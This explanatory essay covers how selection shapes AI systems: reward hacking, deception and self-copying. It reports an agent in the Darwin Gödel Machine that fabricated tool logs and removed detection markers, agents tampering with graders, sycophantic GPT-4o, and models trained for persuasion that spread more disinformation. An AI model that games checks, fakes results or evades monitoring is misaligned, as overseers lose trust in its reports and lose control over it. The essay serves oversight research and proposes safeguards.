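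Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three older models. Average resources grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not with Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Even with Claude, cooperation took hold in only three of the five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away at least 50% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This suggests that cooperation takes hold only if initial giving is above some threshold, but five runs are too few to establish that.

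It is unclear how much selection contributed to the different results. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The models may have tended to rewrite strategies in those directions whichever agents survived, and this tendency could explain the results more than the survival of cooperative agents does. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility and suggest testing new agents against a fixed set of opponents. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen survivors would be another way to separate the effects of selection and rewriting.

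### When the winners exploit the test

Selection can change correlated traits even when the criterion works as intended. Sometimes the easiest way to raise a score is to exploit a gap in the measurement, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Lehman and colleagues collected many such cases from experiments with simulated creatures and programs. When Karl Sims selected virtual creatures for their average speed over the ground, he got tall, rigid bodies that reached high speeds by falling over. In another project, GenProg, a program for repairing software, changed a faulty sorting program so that it always returned an empty list. This passed the test because an empty list has nothing out of order.

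Some exploits raise the scores of variants other than the one that found them. In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. Many programs suddenly got perfect scores because one of them had deleted the target files. With the files missing, the scoring program gave full marks to that program and its peers. Copying any of these top-scoring programs would have preserved broken code.

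Digital organisms can also evolve to behave differently under test. The biologist Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates levelled off, then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test but still replicated quickly outside it.

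Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and a chance to replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the main environment and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors had. These organisms were tiny programs that did not understand what a test was, so this kind of failure requires neither intelligence nor intent.

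In a more recent case, the Darwin Gödel Machine's language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary command and result instead of running the command. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that invented a log of successful tests and later treated the log as evidence that its code worked.

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search of 150 rounds to fix this problem. The system added special markers to the log whenever an agent actually used a tool. If those markers also appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model had imitated a tool call, and the agent lost points. Each agent's score was its average over three tasks, with a maximum of 2. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents because they had found that agents cheated more often when they could see it.

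One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two edits. It had removed the markers the checker looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the false tool calls continued undetected. The second-best agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting false tool results from the text. A rule that kept only the top scorer would have chosen the agent that cheated.

The edit looks harmless. It replaced the markers with a tidier log format, and its comment described it as a structural improvement. The edit and comment don't show whether the model was trying to defeat the checker, but selection would have favoured the edit either way. The researchers noticed the problem because they had kept a readable record of every change.

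### Harris's model and the reward for deception

Harris's model of self-designing AI systems represents all possible designs as a tree. Each point is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with some probability. A lineage never returns to an earlier program, unlike DNA mutations, which can reverse. People control only fitness, which is the computing power that each program's descendants receive.

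A design's long-term success depends on its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its whole line of descendants grows per generation in the long run. This can differ from the design's own fitness, because its descendants may be better or worse. The average is a geometric mean, so bad generations count heavily. Suppose one line's average fitness alternates between 1 and 4, while another's is always 2.2. The first line has the higher arithmetic mean, 2.5, but it grows by a factor of 4 every two generations, while the second grows by a factor of 4.84. Their exponents are therefore 2 and 2.2. If the lines start at equal size, the first will be less than 1% of the size of the second after 50 generations.

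A child's exponent can't be higher than its parent's, because the child's descendants are also the parent's. If all the exponents exist, only lines that keep the original ancestor's exponent can retain a share of the population over time.

The two conditions mentioned earlier, an upper limit on fitness and a fixed chance of exact copying, bring average fitness to its maximum because they preserve good designs. Some design eventually comes close to the maximum, and its locked copies, which produce only identical copies, keep multiplying at that rate. Other high-fitness lines can't catch up because they keep losing part of their offspring to new locked copies. A fixed chance of producing an equally fit but different child is a weaker condition. If the chance is one in ten, it guarantees only that long-run growth is at least a tenth of the maximum.

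The fittest systems are not necessarily the most useful. If usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and has upper and lower limits, average usefulness settles at the level typical of the fittest designs, which could be high or low. But if one bad system could do unlimited damage, even a tiny remaining share of such systems might outweigh all the others.

Harris then supposes that people judge which systems deserve more computing power, and that deceiving them helps:

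fitness = contribution of capability + contribution of deception

Suppose capability can add up to 10 to a system's fitness and deception up to 2. Fitness reaches its maximum of 12 only if both are at their maximum, so selection that maximises fitness must maximise both. If a fully capable, honest line with a fitness of 10 and an equally capable, deceptive line with a fitness of 12 started at the same size, the honest line would be less than 3% of the size of the deceptive one after twenty generations. If deception added only 0.1, the honest line would still halve relative to the deceptive one, but over about 70 generations.

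This result depends on Harris's assumption that capability and deception are independent, so that a deceptive system is just as likely as an honest one to design capable successors. If deception took effort away from useful work, a system might not be able to combine maximum capability with maximum deception, and the highest achievable total score might involve little deception. If evaluators caught deceptive systems often enough and cut their computing power, deception would lower fitness. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems and any change in how people evaluate them. But it takes fewer assumptions to show that a combined score can reward a system for misleading its evaluators even when the system is already as capable as it can get.

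Harris tentatively advises basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. He accepts that systems could still exploit those criteria, but thinks using them would remove the specific pressure to deceive people.

Taking people out of the scoring removes the reward for persuading them, but the cases above suggest that it doesn't remove the reward for misleading the scoring program. A token count is objective, yet selecting on it ruined accuracy. Sims's speed measure and GenProg's sorting test were objective too. Ofria's organisms evolved to pass an automated test by behaving differently in it, and the agent that removed the markers defeated an automated detector. Automated scores also aren't always objective, since a language model used as a judge may be open to persuasion in much the same way as a person.

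Objective scoring is still useful where a program can check everything that matters. Where it can't, a developer needs to look for changes that the score doesn't measure.

### A checking procedure

1. Run unselected control lineages. They should use the same starting variants and mutation operator as the selected population, and go through about as many rewrites, but with parents chosen at random. The difference between the start and the controls estimates the bias in mutation, and the difference between the controls and the selected population estimates the effect of selection. Several controls are necessary because each drifts in its own way, as the foxes may have done. They are cheap, since a control lineage needs scoring only at the start and the end.

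2. Measure a panel of unselected traits before and after. It could include cost, answer length, refusals, false reports of success and a few unrelated skills, which evolution strategies in particular can erode. The runs should be separate from those used for selection. If someone thinks of another trait later, the developer can restore the original variant and measure it then. With twenty traits and the usual 5% significance level, one will appear to have changed by chance on average, so any suspicious result needs a second test on new runs.

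The three tests proposed for the foxes work well here. Stored ancestors show when a trait appeared, the controls show whether it is unusually common, and comparing variants within the selected population shows whether higher scorers have more of it. A trait may fail the last test because it was simply inherited from a successful founder. In the token market, one founder's descendants made up 93% of the final agents on average, so any quirk of that founder's prompt could have spread with them. Repeating the whole search helps identify such accidents.

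3. Set minimum standards instead of adding everything into one score. In a combined score, a large gain in one trait can pay for a loss in another. At the end of Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, the average agent from the accuracy market used 283 more tokens per answer than the one from the token market, but made 84 fewer errors per hundred answers. If a market charged for tokens and also fined errors, the accurate agent would come out ahead only if the fine was more than about 337 units. A developer who instead requires 90% accuracy, then chooses the cheapest agent that meets it, doesn't have to guess the right fine.

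Minimum standards need enough testing and some margin. An agent with a true accuracy of 85% has about a 40% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 questions right, but only about a 3% chance of getting at least 180 of 200. Exceeding a minimum also doesn't improve an agent's chance of being selected, so if maintaining a trait lowers the score used for selection, that trait will tend to fall until it is close to the minimum.

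4. Examine the winning lineage. Reading each edit between the original and the winner can reveal a deleted check or a disabled log, especially where the score jumps suddenly. It also helps to run the trait panel on stored ancestors to find the edit after which a trait changed, then undo that edit in a copy of the winner. If the score drops but performance on a separate test doesn't, the edit was probably exploiting the criterion.

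When a variant is caught cheating, the developer should repair the test, rescore the stored variants and restart from an ancestor that predates the edit that let it cheat. If the developer only deletes that variant, its relatives may still carry the same edit, and any later variant that finds it will still score well on the faulty test. Selection will also favour exploits that reviewers miss if the developer only rejects the ones they catch.

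## Who does the selecting: developers, users and markets

A developer who runs a selection programme chooses the criterion and which variants to copy. Once a system is on sale, other people influence both decisions. Users switch to models they like, companies imitate products that sell, and developers retrain their models on customers' ratings. The combined result may be something none of them wanted.

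In breeder selection, people set the criterion and control copying, while in open selection nobody does. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the example of Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Parasites evolved, and so did parasites of the parasites, but all stayed inside a sealed system.

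Many real cases fall in between. When users choose among chatbots, each applies their own criterion, but nobody chooses the combined one, and the companies still control the files. When a company imitates a rival's successful product, the design spreads without any file being copied. When a developer retrains a model on users' approval scores, the developer still decides how much the scores count and whether to release the result. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for something similar in farming, where people who favour certain animals can change a breed without planning to.

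### Approval as a training signal

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

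OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release it. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

The trial with users was a poor check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. If flattery raised ratings in training, it would probably raise them in the trial too. The testers' impressions were closer to an independent measure. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users can rate an answer within seconds, but the harm from bad encouragement may take weeks to appear.

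The episode shows that a company can train a model away from its own stated aims by giving users' approval more weight. It doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things together and published no figures for their separate effects. It also wasn't a contest among many variants. OpenAI could reverse the change within days because it controlled every copy. The company has since said that it will let behaviour problems block a launch even when trials with users look good.

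### Training for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the effect of approval more directly. They trained two 8-billion-weight models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One training method made the model more likely to write the version the majority chose. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

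El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for faults in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories. The table shows results for text feedback. "Wins" is the share of contests that the trained model won against its untrained version, so 50% means no improvement.

| Task and fault | Qwen wins | Qwen fault rate | Llama wins | Llama fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
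| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.69% → 29.87% | 54.9% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 57.5% | 1.60% → 1.86% | 52.4% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Faults became more common in nine of the ten cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In the tenth case, Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation even as they became more popular.

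The paper's headline figures are relative changes and can mislead. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of messages, or from about 17 to 49. That increase is too large to attribute to chance, but Qwen's increase in misrepresentation is only about four messages. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, although the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

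El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same share as in the simulation. This supports the sales result for one model, but it doesn't show that real voters or social media users would reward the same messages. El and Zou also mainly compare the trained models with untrained ones. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from the audience's choices and how much from retraining a model on its own writing.

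### The argument that competition favours selfish systems

Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that such pressures will grow as companies and governments hand more decisions to AI. His premises are that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that competition may weaken safety measures enough for natural selection to shape AI.

Hendrycks argues that an agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second should do better whenever an undetected violation would benefit it. Companies with less successful agents would then copy the more successful one. Careful developers wouldn't prevent this, because less careful ones could outcompete them. Hendrycks doubts that kinship and reciprocity, which can favor altruism among animals and people, would make advanced AI systems altruistic towards humans.

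Whether an agent benefits from breaking rules depends on enforcement and on how well the agent judges risk. If a violation gains the agent 1 unit and getting caught loses it 20, breaking the rule is worthwhile on average only when the chance of getting caught is below 5%. An agent that breaks the rule because it underestimates that chance will do worse on average than a law-abiding one.

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but object that dog breeding meets them too and has produced many meek and obedient dogs. Biologists usually call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction. By that test current AI is domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. They add that domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and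 may build AI weapons. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerous if they "went feral" by reproducing without human supervision and competing over many generations.

Part of this disagreement is about what "selfish" means. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. Boudry and Friederich mean a system that pursues its own survival whatever its designers want. A chatbot that spreads because people find it addictive could be selfish in the first sense but not the second.

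Market competition is more likely to remove faults that customers notice and dislike than faults that please them or harm someone else. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying and nuclear power became safer despite commercial competition, with help from regulation and, in aviation, from passengers who cared about safety. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. But plane crashes are obvious and harm the airline's own customers. In contrast, the users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o liked it, and El and Zou note that the public usually suffers the harm from disinformation.

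Boudry and Friederich also consider the objection that developers don't understand how their models work inside. They answer that breeders selected plants and animals for centuries without understanding genetics. Selection can therefore be deliberate without such knowledge, but it can still go wrong, as in their own example of potato varieties that turned poisonous.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

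In a 2026 PNAS paper, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argue that "evolvable AI" may soon emerge. They use the term for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, contrasts "breeder" scenarios with "ecosystem" scenarios of open selection, in which control erodes and even very simple systems evolve to cheat and deceive.

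They think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers select for milk or fur, which hardly affects their control over the animals, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people stay in control. Boudry replied in a letter to PNAS and at greater length in an essay, a version of which Quillette published as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Boudry points to chess programs, which show that a system can become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with a command line can change files, including those used to monitor it.

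Researchers could test whether controllability changes as a correlated trait when agents are selected for task success. They could run the selection over many rounds, keep unselected lineages as controls, and measure whether the selected agents became worse at accepting corrections or shutting down when told to.

Müller and colleagues' second argument is that once a developer publishes a model's weights, users, hobbyists and competitors all select among its copies, which looks more like ecology than farming. Even if the developer selects for obedience, platforms may select for engagement and attackers for offensive ability. Boudry answers that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, and that varied preferences among selectors make it less likely that all AI will develop in one direction. An addictive chatbot would be harmful in the way cigarettes are, because people designed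 it to sell. This is a good reason not to call the process blind, but it's less reassuring about the harm. Varied preferences also help only with traits on which users differ, so having many selectors won't prevent flattery if most users reward it.

Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program, as a step towards open selection. Boudry disagrees, pointing out that people chose its benchmarks and that success on them largely determined which agents had offspring. He is right that people set the criterion, but they can still select something they didn't want. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect its false tool calls.

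Boudry argues that language models produce deceptive text mainly because they continue stories in the way their training data suggests, and that companies select against deception by retraining models that show it. Whether this works depends on how much deception developers catch. If deceptive variants get 20% more copies than honest ones, developers have to find and remove more than a sixth of them in each generation to make them rarer. The variants that escape are likely to be harder to detect, so developers may struggle to keep removing enough of them.

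Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. They argue that people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that this behaviour is not yet a result of evolution, but say it makes a transition to open selection possible. Because society might collapse, they invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm.

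In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. He cites opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of more harmful fossil fuels. He concedes that people will probably have to judge AI by its behaviour, as breeders have always judged animals. But he argues that a deployed language model has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, because its future copying doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds.

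The GPT-4o update is a counterexample to that last claim if "stake" means only that behaviour affects copying. OpenAI used ratings of its models' answers as a training signal, so behaviour that users approved of became more common in the next version, whether or not the model wanted approval.

The two sides are closer on policy than their argument suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He also agrees that imperfect attempts to eradicate such agents would favour those best at escaping, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest with no final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Müller and colleagues, however, think the possible harm is too serious to wait for evidence. More data could help establish how quickly agents could become self-sustaining, but it wouldn't fully settle how much benefit to give up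 for protection against an uncertain catastrophe, which is a question of values.

### From a warning to a threshold

In the same exchange, Rana and Singh argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and open selection until someone makes it measurable. They propose checking whether an AI system can create new instances of itself, pass on changes, and produce variation, whether anything selects among its variants, and whether it has access to tools, cloud computing or other outside resources. They would prohibit agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and developers would have to show in advance that shutdown works under unfamiliar conditions.

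These requirements are useful, but Rana and Singh give no numerical thresholds. One possible measure, borrowed from the study of epidemics, is the average number of lasting copies that each copy makes without anyone's approval. If it is below one, every lineage eventually dies out unless people help it. If it is above one, a lineage can keep growing, and heritable differences between copies could then be enough for open selection. A single successful act of self-copying shows only that the number is above zero, not that it exceeds one.

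### When rewarding helpful systems works

Even if AI systems come to copy themselves, people could influence which ones spread by helping those that behave well. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this possibility. Each AI lineage consists of many instances, and in any generation a share f of them are aligned, meaning they spend a fraction c of their resources on a service to people. The rest are self-directed and use all their resources to copy themselves. The share f is inherited.

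Occasionally, with probability p per generation, a failure hits every instance in the lineage at once. People then restore aligned instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s, so s is the accuracy of their help. Suppose that instances can't restore themselves and people give no other rewards. If a restored instance leaves h copies and a self-directed one leaves m in normal times, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

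p × log[h(1 − s + f(2s − 1))] + (1 − p) × log[m(1 − fc)]

The first term rises with f if s is above one half, because aligned instances get more help after a failure. The second term falls with f, because the service has a cost. Starting from a lineage with no aligned instances, a small increase in f pays only if

p(2s − 1)/(1 − s) > (1 − p)c

If failures occur in 2% of generations and the service uses 10% of resources, selection favours a completely self-directed lineage unless accuracy s exceeds about 85.5%, even though people help aligned instances more often. At 90% accuracy, selection favours an aligned share of about 8%. Even at perfect accuracy the share is only 20%, because failures are rare while the service uses resources constantly. If instances can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can, the favoured aligned share is zero at any accuracy.

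The 85.5% threshold applies only if people reward instances solely by restoring them after failures. If people also reward instances in normal times, with the same accuracy s, selection favours full alignment when (2s − 1) × reward is at least c. At 80% accuracy, a reward worth 17% of an instance's normal growth is enough. Help given equally to aligned and self-directed instances never favours alignment.

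The calculation also assumes that instances act independently, so having some aligned members can protect a lineage. But copies of one model may all behave alike. Lo and Zhao show that a mixed lineage then has no advantage, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With the same figures, selection favours full alignment only if accuracy exceeds about 99.4%.

Penalties can fail for a related reason. In one example, the evaluator misjudges 10% of instances. Aligned behaviour reduces an instance's growth by 10%, faking it by 15%, and avoiding evaluation altogether by 20%. Honest compliance does best only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an instance's growth. If the penalty is weaker, instances do better by ignoring the rules. Stronger penalties slow the honest instances that are misjudged so much that faking compliance becomes the better strategy. Lo and Zhao mention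 a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. This shows that agents can attack an evaluation, but it doesn't test the model's prediction about penalties.

People may also stop checking. Evaluating AI systems takes effort, but everyone can benefit from the result, so those who leave the work to others do better. The model treats careful checking as an inherited human trait. This is one of its less realistic features, since a government can hire inspectors without any change in inherited traits. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts because the quantities in them are hard to estimate. The cost c is especially uncertain. It may be negative for a service that customers pay for,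 and alignment would then need no extra reward. The model is more relevant to services that nobody pays for.

### Telling which regime a system is in

An observer can usually place a system in one of the table's columns by asking who can copy it, who pays to run it, who can stop its lineage, and whether its traits persist across versions. The last column describes a hypothetical agent that has spread outside anyone's control.

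| | Company-hosted chatbot | Model with published weights | Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent spreading on hijacked computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can copy it? | The company | Anyone with the files | The researchers' program | The agent |
| Who pays for its running? | The company and its customers | Whoever runs a copy | The researchers | Owners of the computers, without agreeing to |
| Who can stop a lineage? | The company | Nobody, once copies are widespread | The researchers | Perhaps nobody |
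| Do traits persist? | If new versions reuse old weights, data or rewards | Yes, in many fine-tunes | Yes, through copied code | Yes, if the copies work |

Who does the selecting can change even if the model doesn't. A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer stop the model's descendants, though each user still decides which copies to run. An agent that earns money and rents its own computers no longer needs a person to choose to keep it running. A company with the legal right to shut down a system may also lack practical control over it, because shutting it down would be too expensive when customers depend on it.

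Whether a trait persists from one model version to the next needs the most testing. A trait that disappears whenever developers train a new model can't build up by selection, however well it spreads within one version. But a trait can survive the replacement of the weights, because the next model may learn from the old one's outputs or from the same users' ratings. An observer can run the same tests on successive versions and, if a trait keeps returning, check which data, rewards or code those versions share.

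## Comparing the pace with breeding, genetic selection and drugs

Selection can build on any trait that persists from one version to the next, and its pace depends on the gain per round and how long each round takes. A round of selection on an AI system often takes hours, compared with about a year for chickens and about thirty years for people. But a short round may produce little gain, or may improve something other than what the developer wanted, so AI systems don't necessarily improve thousands of times as fast.

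### Finding a common measure

A fair comparison covers the gain per cycle, the time per cycle and the cost. It also covers whether the change is reversible and whether later gains add to earlier ones.

The gain is the hardest of these to compare, because IQ points, eggs and benchmark points have no common scale. Test makers set IQ scores to have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score gives a person's position among other people. A hen's egg yield is a count. A benchmark score depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers chose, and dropping the ten easiest would lower most scores without changing any system.

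It helps to divide each gain by the standard deviation of the starting population. Animal breeders also divide the breeder's equation by the length of a cycle:

gain per year = selection intensity × accuracy × standard deviation of true values / years per cycle

Accuracy is the correlation between the measurement and the trait that the selector wants. In the terms used earlier, it is √reliability × validity.

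Gains measured in standard deviations can still mislead, because they depend on how much the starting prompts vary. Suppose one developer starts with nearly identical prompts, whose pass rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and another starts with varied prompts, whose pass rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. If both gain 5 points, the first has gained ten standard deviations and the second has gained one. The number of cycles per year and the accuracy of the measurement are often more informative than the total gain.

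### Chickens and bacteria

*Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005* (Zuidhof et al., 2014) reports how half a century of breeding changed broilers, the chickens raised for meat. The researchers raised a 2005 commercial strain alongside two strains that the University of Alberta had kept without selection since 1957 and 1978. All the birds ate the same feed, so the differences between strains were genetic. At 56 days, the 1957 birds weighed 905 grams on average, the 1978 birds 1,808 grams and the 2005 birds 4,202 grams.

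If the weights of the 1957 birds had a standard deviation of 12% of the average, which is plausible for chickens, the gain was about 30 standard deviations in 48 years, or 0.6 a year. With one generation a year, the breeder's equation gives the same rate for a heritability of 0.3 and a selection intensity of 2, neither of which is unusual. The total gain is large because breeders kept selecting for decades and could weigh a bird cheaply and accurately within weeks of hatching.

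Bacteria reproduce much faster. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put the same strain of *E. coli* into twelve flasks. Almost every day since then, someone has moved a hundredth of each population into fresh sugar solution, where it grows back a hundredfold. This takes log₂ 100, or 6.6, generations, so each generation lasts about 3.6 hours. The fastest-growing bacteria leave the most descendants without anyone scoring them, so there is no delay between measuring and copying.

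The laboratory freezes a sample of the bacteria every 500 generations and can later revive them to compete against their descendants. *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski, 2013) used these samples to follow 50,000 generations. In competition with their ancestor, the bacteria's growth rate rose by roughly a third in the first 2,000 generations, which took ten months. After 50,000 generations, or more than twenty years, it had risen by about 70%. Progress kept slowing, but a curve without an upper limit fitted the data better than one that levels off.

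About fifty generations of breeding more than quadrupled the weight of chickens, while 50,000 generations less than doubled the growth rate of Lenski's bacteria. The traits are too different for a strict comparison, but the number of generations is clearly a poor guide to the gain. The chickens started with plenty of genetic variation and reshuffled it in every generation. The bacteria started as near-identical copies and don't recombine, so their improvement depended on new useful mutations. Their gain can't be measured in standard deviations of the starting population, because that population had almost no variation. A developer who starts with a single agent has the same problem and has to measure the gain against the spread among its first altered copies.

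Some improvements also depend on earlier changes. After about 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations began to feed on citrate, which had always been in the flasks but which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) restarted the population from frozen samples of different ages. The ability evolved again much more readily from later samples than from early ones, so earlier mutations must have made it more likely to evolve. This is a biological argument for keeping an archive, since nobody could have recognised those mutations as valuable when they happened.

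### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. Parents can have the embryos' DNA tested and choose one embryo by its polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants on a trait. This is a single round of best-of-n selection, with no new mutations.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, concluded that selecting embryos could have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos could have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The highest predicted IQ among ten embryos would then be about 11.5 points above the average.

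Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, simulated embryos from the DNA of real adults and used a score that people could calculate at the time. Selecting from five embryos, a typical number for one IVF cycle, gained about 2.5 IQ points, and selecting from ten gained about 3.

Most of the gap comes from how well the score predicts IQ. If a score explains a share v of the variation in IQ, the expected advantage of the top embryo over the average one is

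gain = expected best of n × 15 × √(v/2)

The formula includes the 2 because the variance of scores among full siblings is half that among unrelated people. The best of ten embryos is expected to score 1.54 standard deviations above average. The table compares this formula with published gains.

| Estimate | Share of variation explained | Gain from the formula | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 score | 4.3% | 3.4 | About 3 |
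| Nucleus Genomics, 2026 score | 19% | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| Upper limit in a 2016–17 analysis | 33% | 9.4 | 9 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, assumed spread | 50% | 11.5 | 11.5 |

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* provides the upper limit by estimating how much a perfect score based on common genetic variants could achieve. The gain grows with the square root of the variation a score explains, so a score has to explain four times as much variation to double the gain. Adding embryos helps even less. Under Karavani and colleagues' approximate formula, choosing the best of 1,000 embryos gives only 1.7 times the gain of choosing the best of ten. Exact figures for a normal distribution give 2.1 times.

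The newest figures come from Nucleus, a company that sells embryo tests. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company advertises a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, which is the gap between the best and the worst. The expected gain over choosing an embryo at random is half as large. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, but it hasn't followed children born from embryos selected this way.

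Critics doubt that scores can do this well. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the gain from ten embryos at about 6 points even with an optimal score of this type. By the formula, such a score would explain about 13% of the variation. Part of the disagreement may be over whether to count variation in test results or in the underlying ability. A short intelligence test is noisy, and if its reliability is 0.65, a score that explains 13% of the variation in test results explains 20% of the variation in ability. The sample also matters, because most studies compare unrelated people, as Lin (2026) points out in *What do polygenic scores really predict?* Scores from such studies can partly reflect differences between families' circumstances, which don't help in choosing between two embryos of the same couple.

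The average gain is also a poor guide to how a particular child will turn out. In one of Karavani and colleagues' examples, parents of average IQ choose the best of ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ, and the child still has about a one-in-four chance of an IQ below 100. The researchers also tested height scores, which are more accurate, on 28 large families with adult children. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five. Guessing would have found the tallest child in about three or four families, so the score helped, but not reliably.

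The US advertising industry's self-regulatory body made a similar point in September 2026. It found that Nucleus's evidence didn't show that the company could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026).

A gain of 3 to 7 IQ points is 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations per generation. With thirty years between generations, that is at most about 0.016 standard deviations a year, roughly a fortieth of the rate for broilers. The gains could accumulate only if the children and their partners' families made the same choice. Shulman and Bostrom saw more potential in eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, which could allow several generations of selection in a laboratory, each of which might take months. But each round would rely on the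 DNA score alone, and nobody could measure an adult's IQ until about twenty years after the last round. If the score became less accurate for unusual combinations of genes, the laboratory would not find out until then.

### Why drugs don't add up

Drugs work within hours, faster than any other method for people. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of people who were not short of sleep. Modafinil, a narcolepsy treatment that keeps people awake, improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations. Methylphenidate (Ritalin), a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, improved it by 0.21, while d-amphetamine had no clear effect. An improvement of 0.12 standard deviations means that the average person on modafinil does better than about 55% of people on a placebo.

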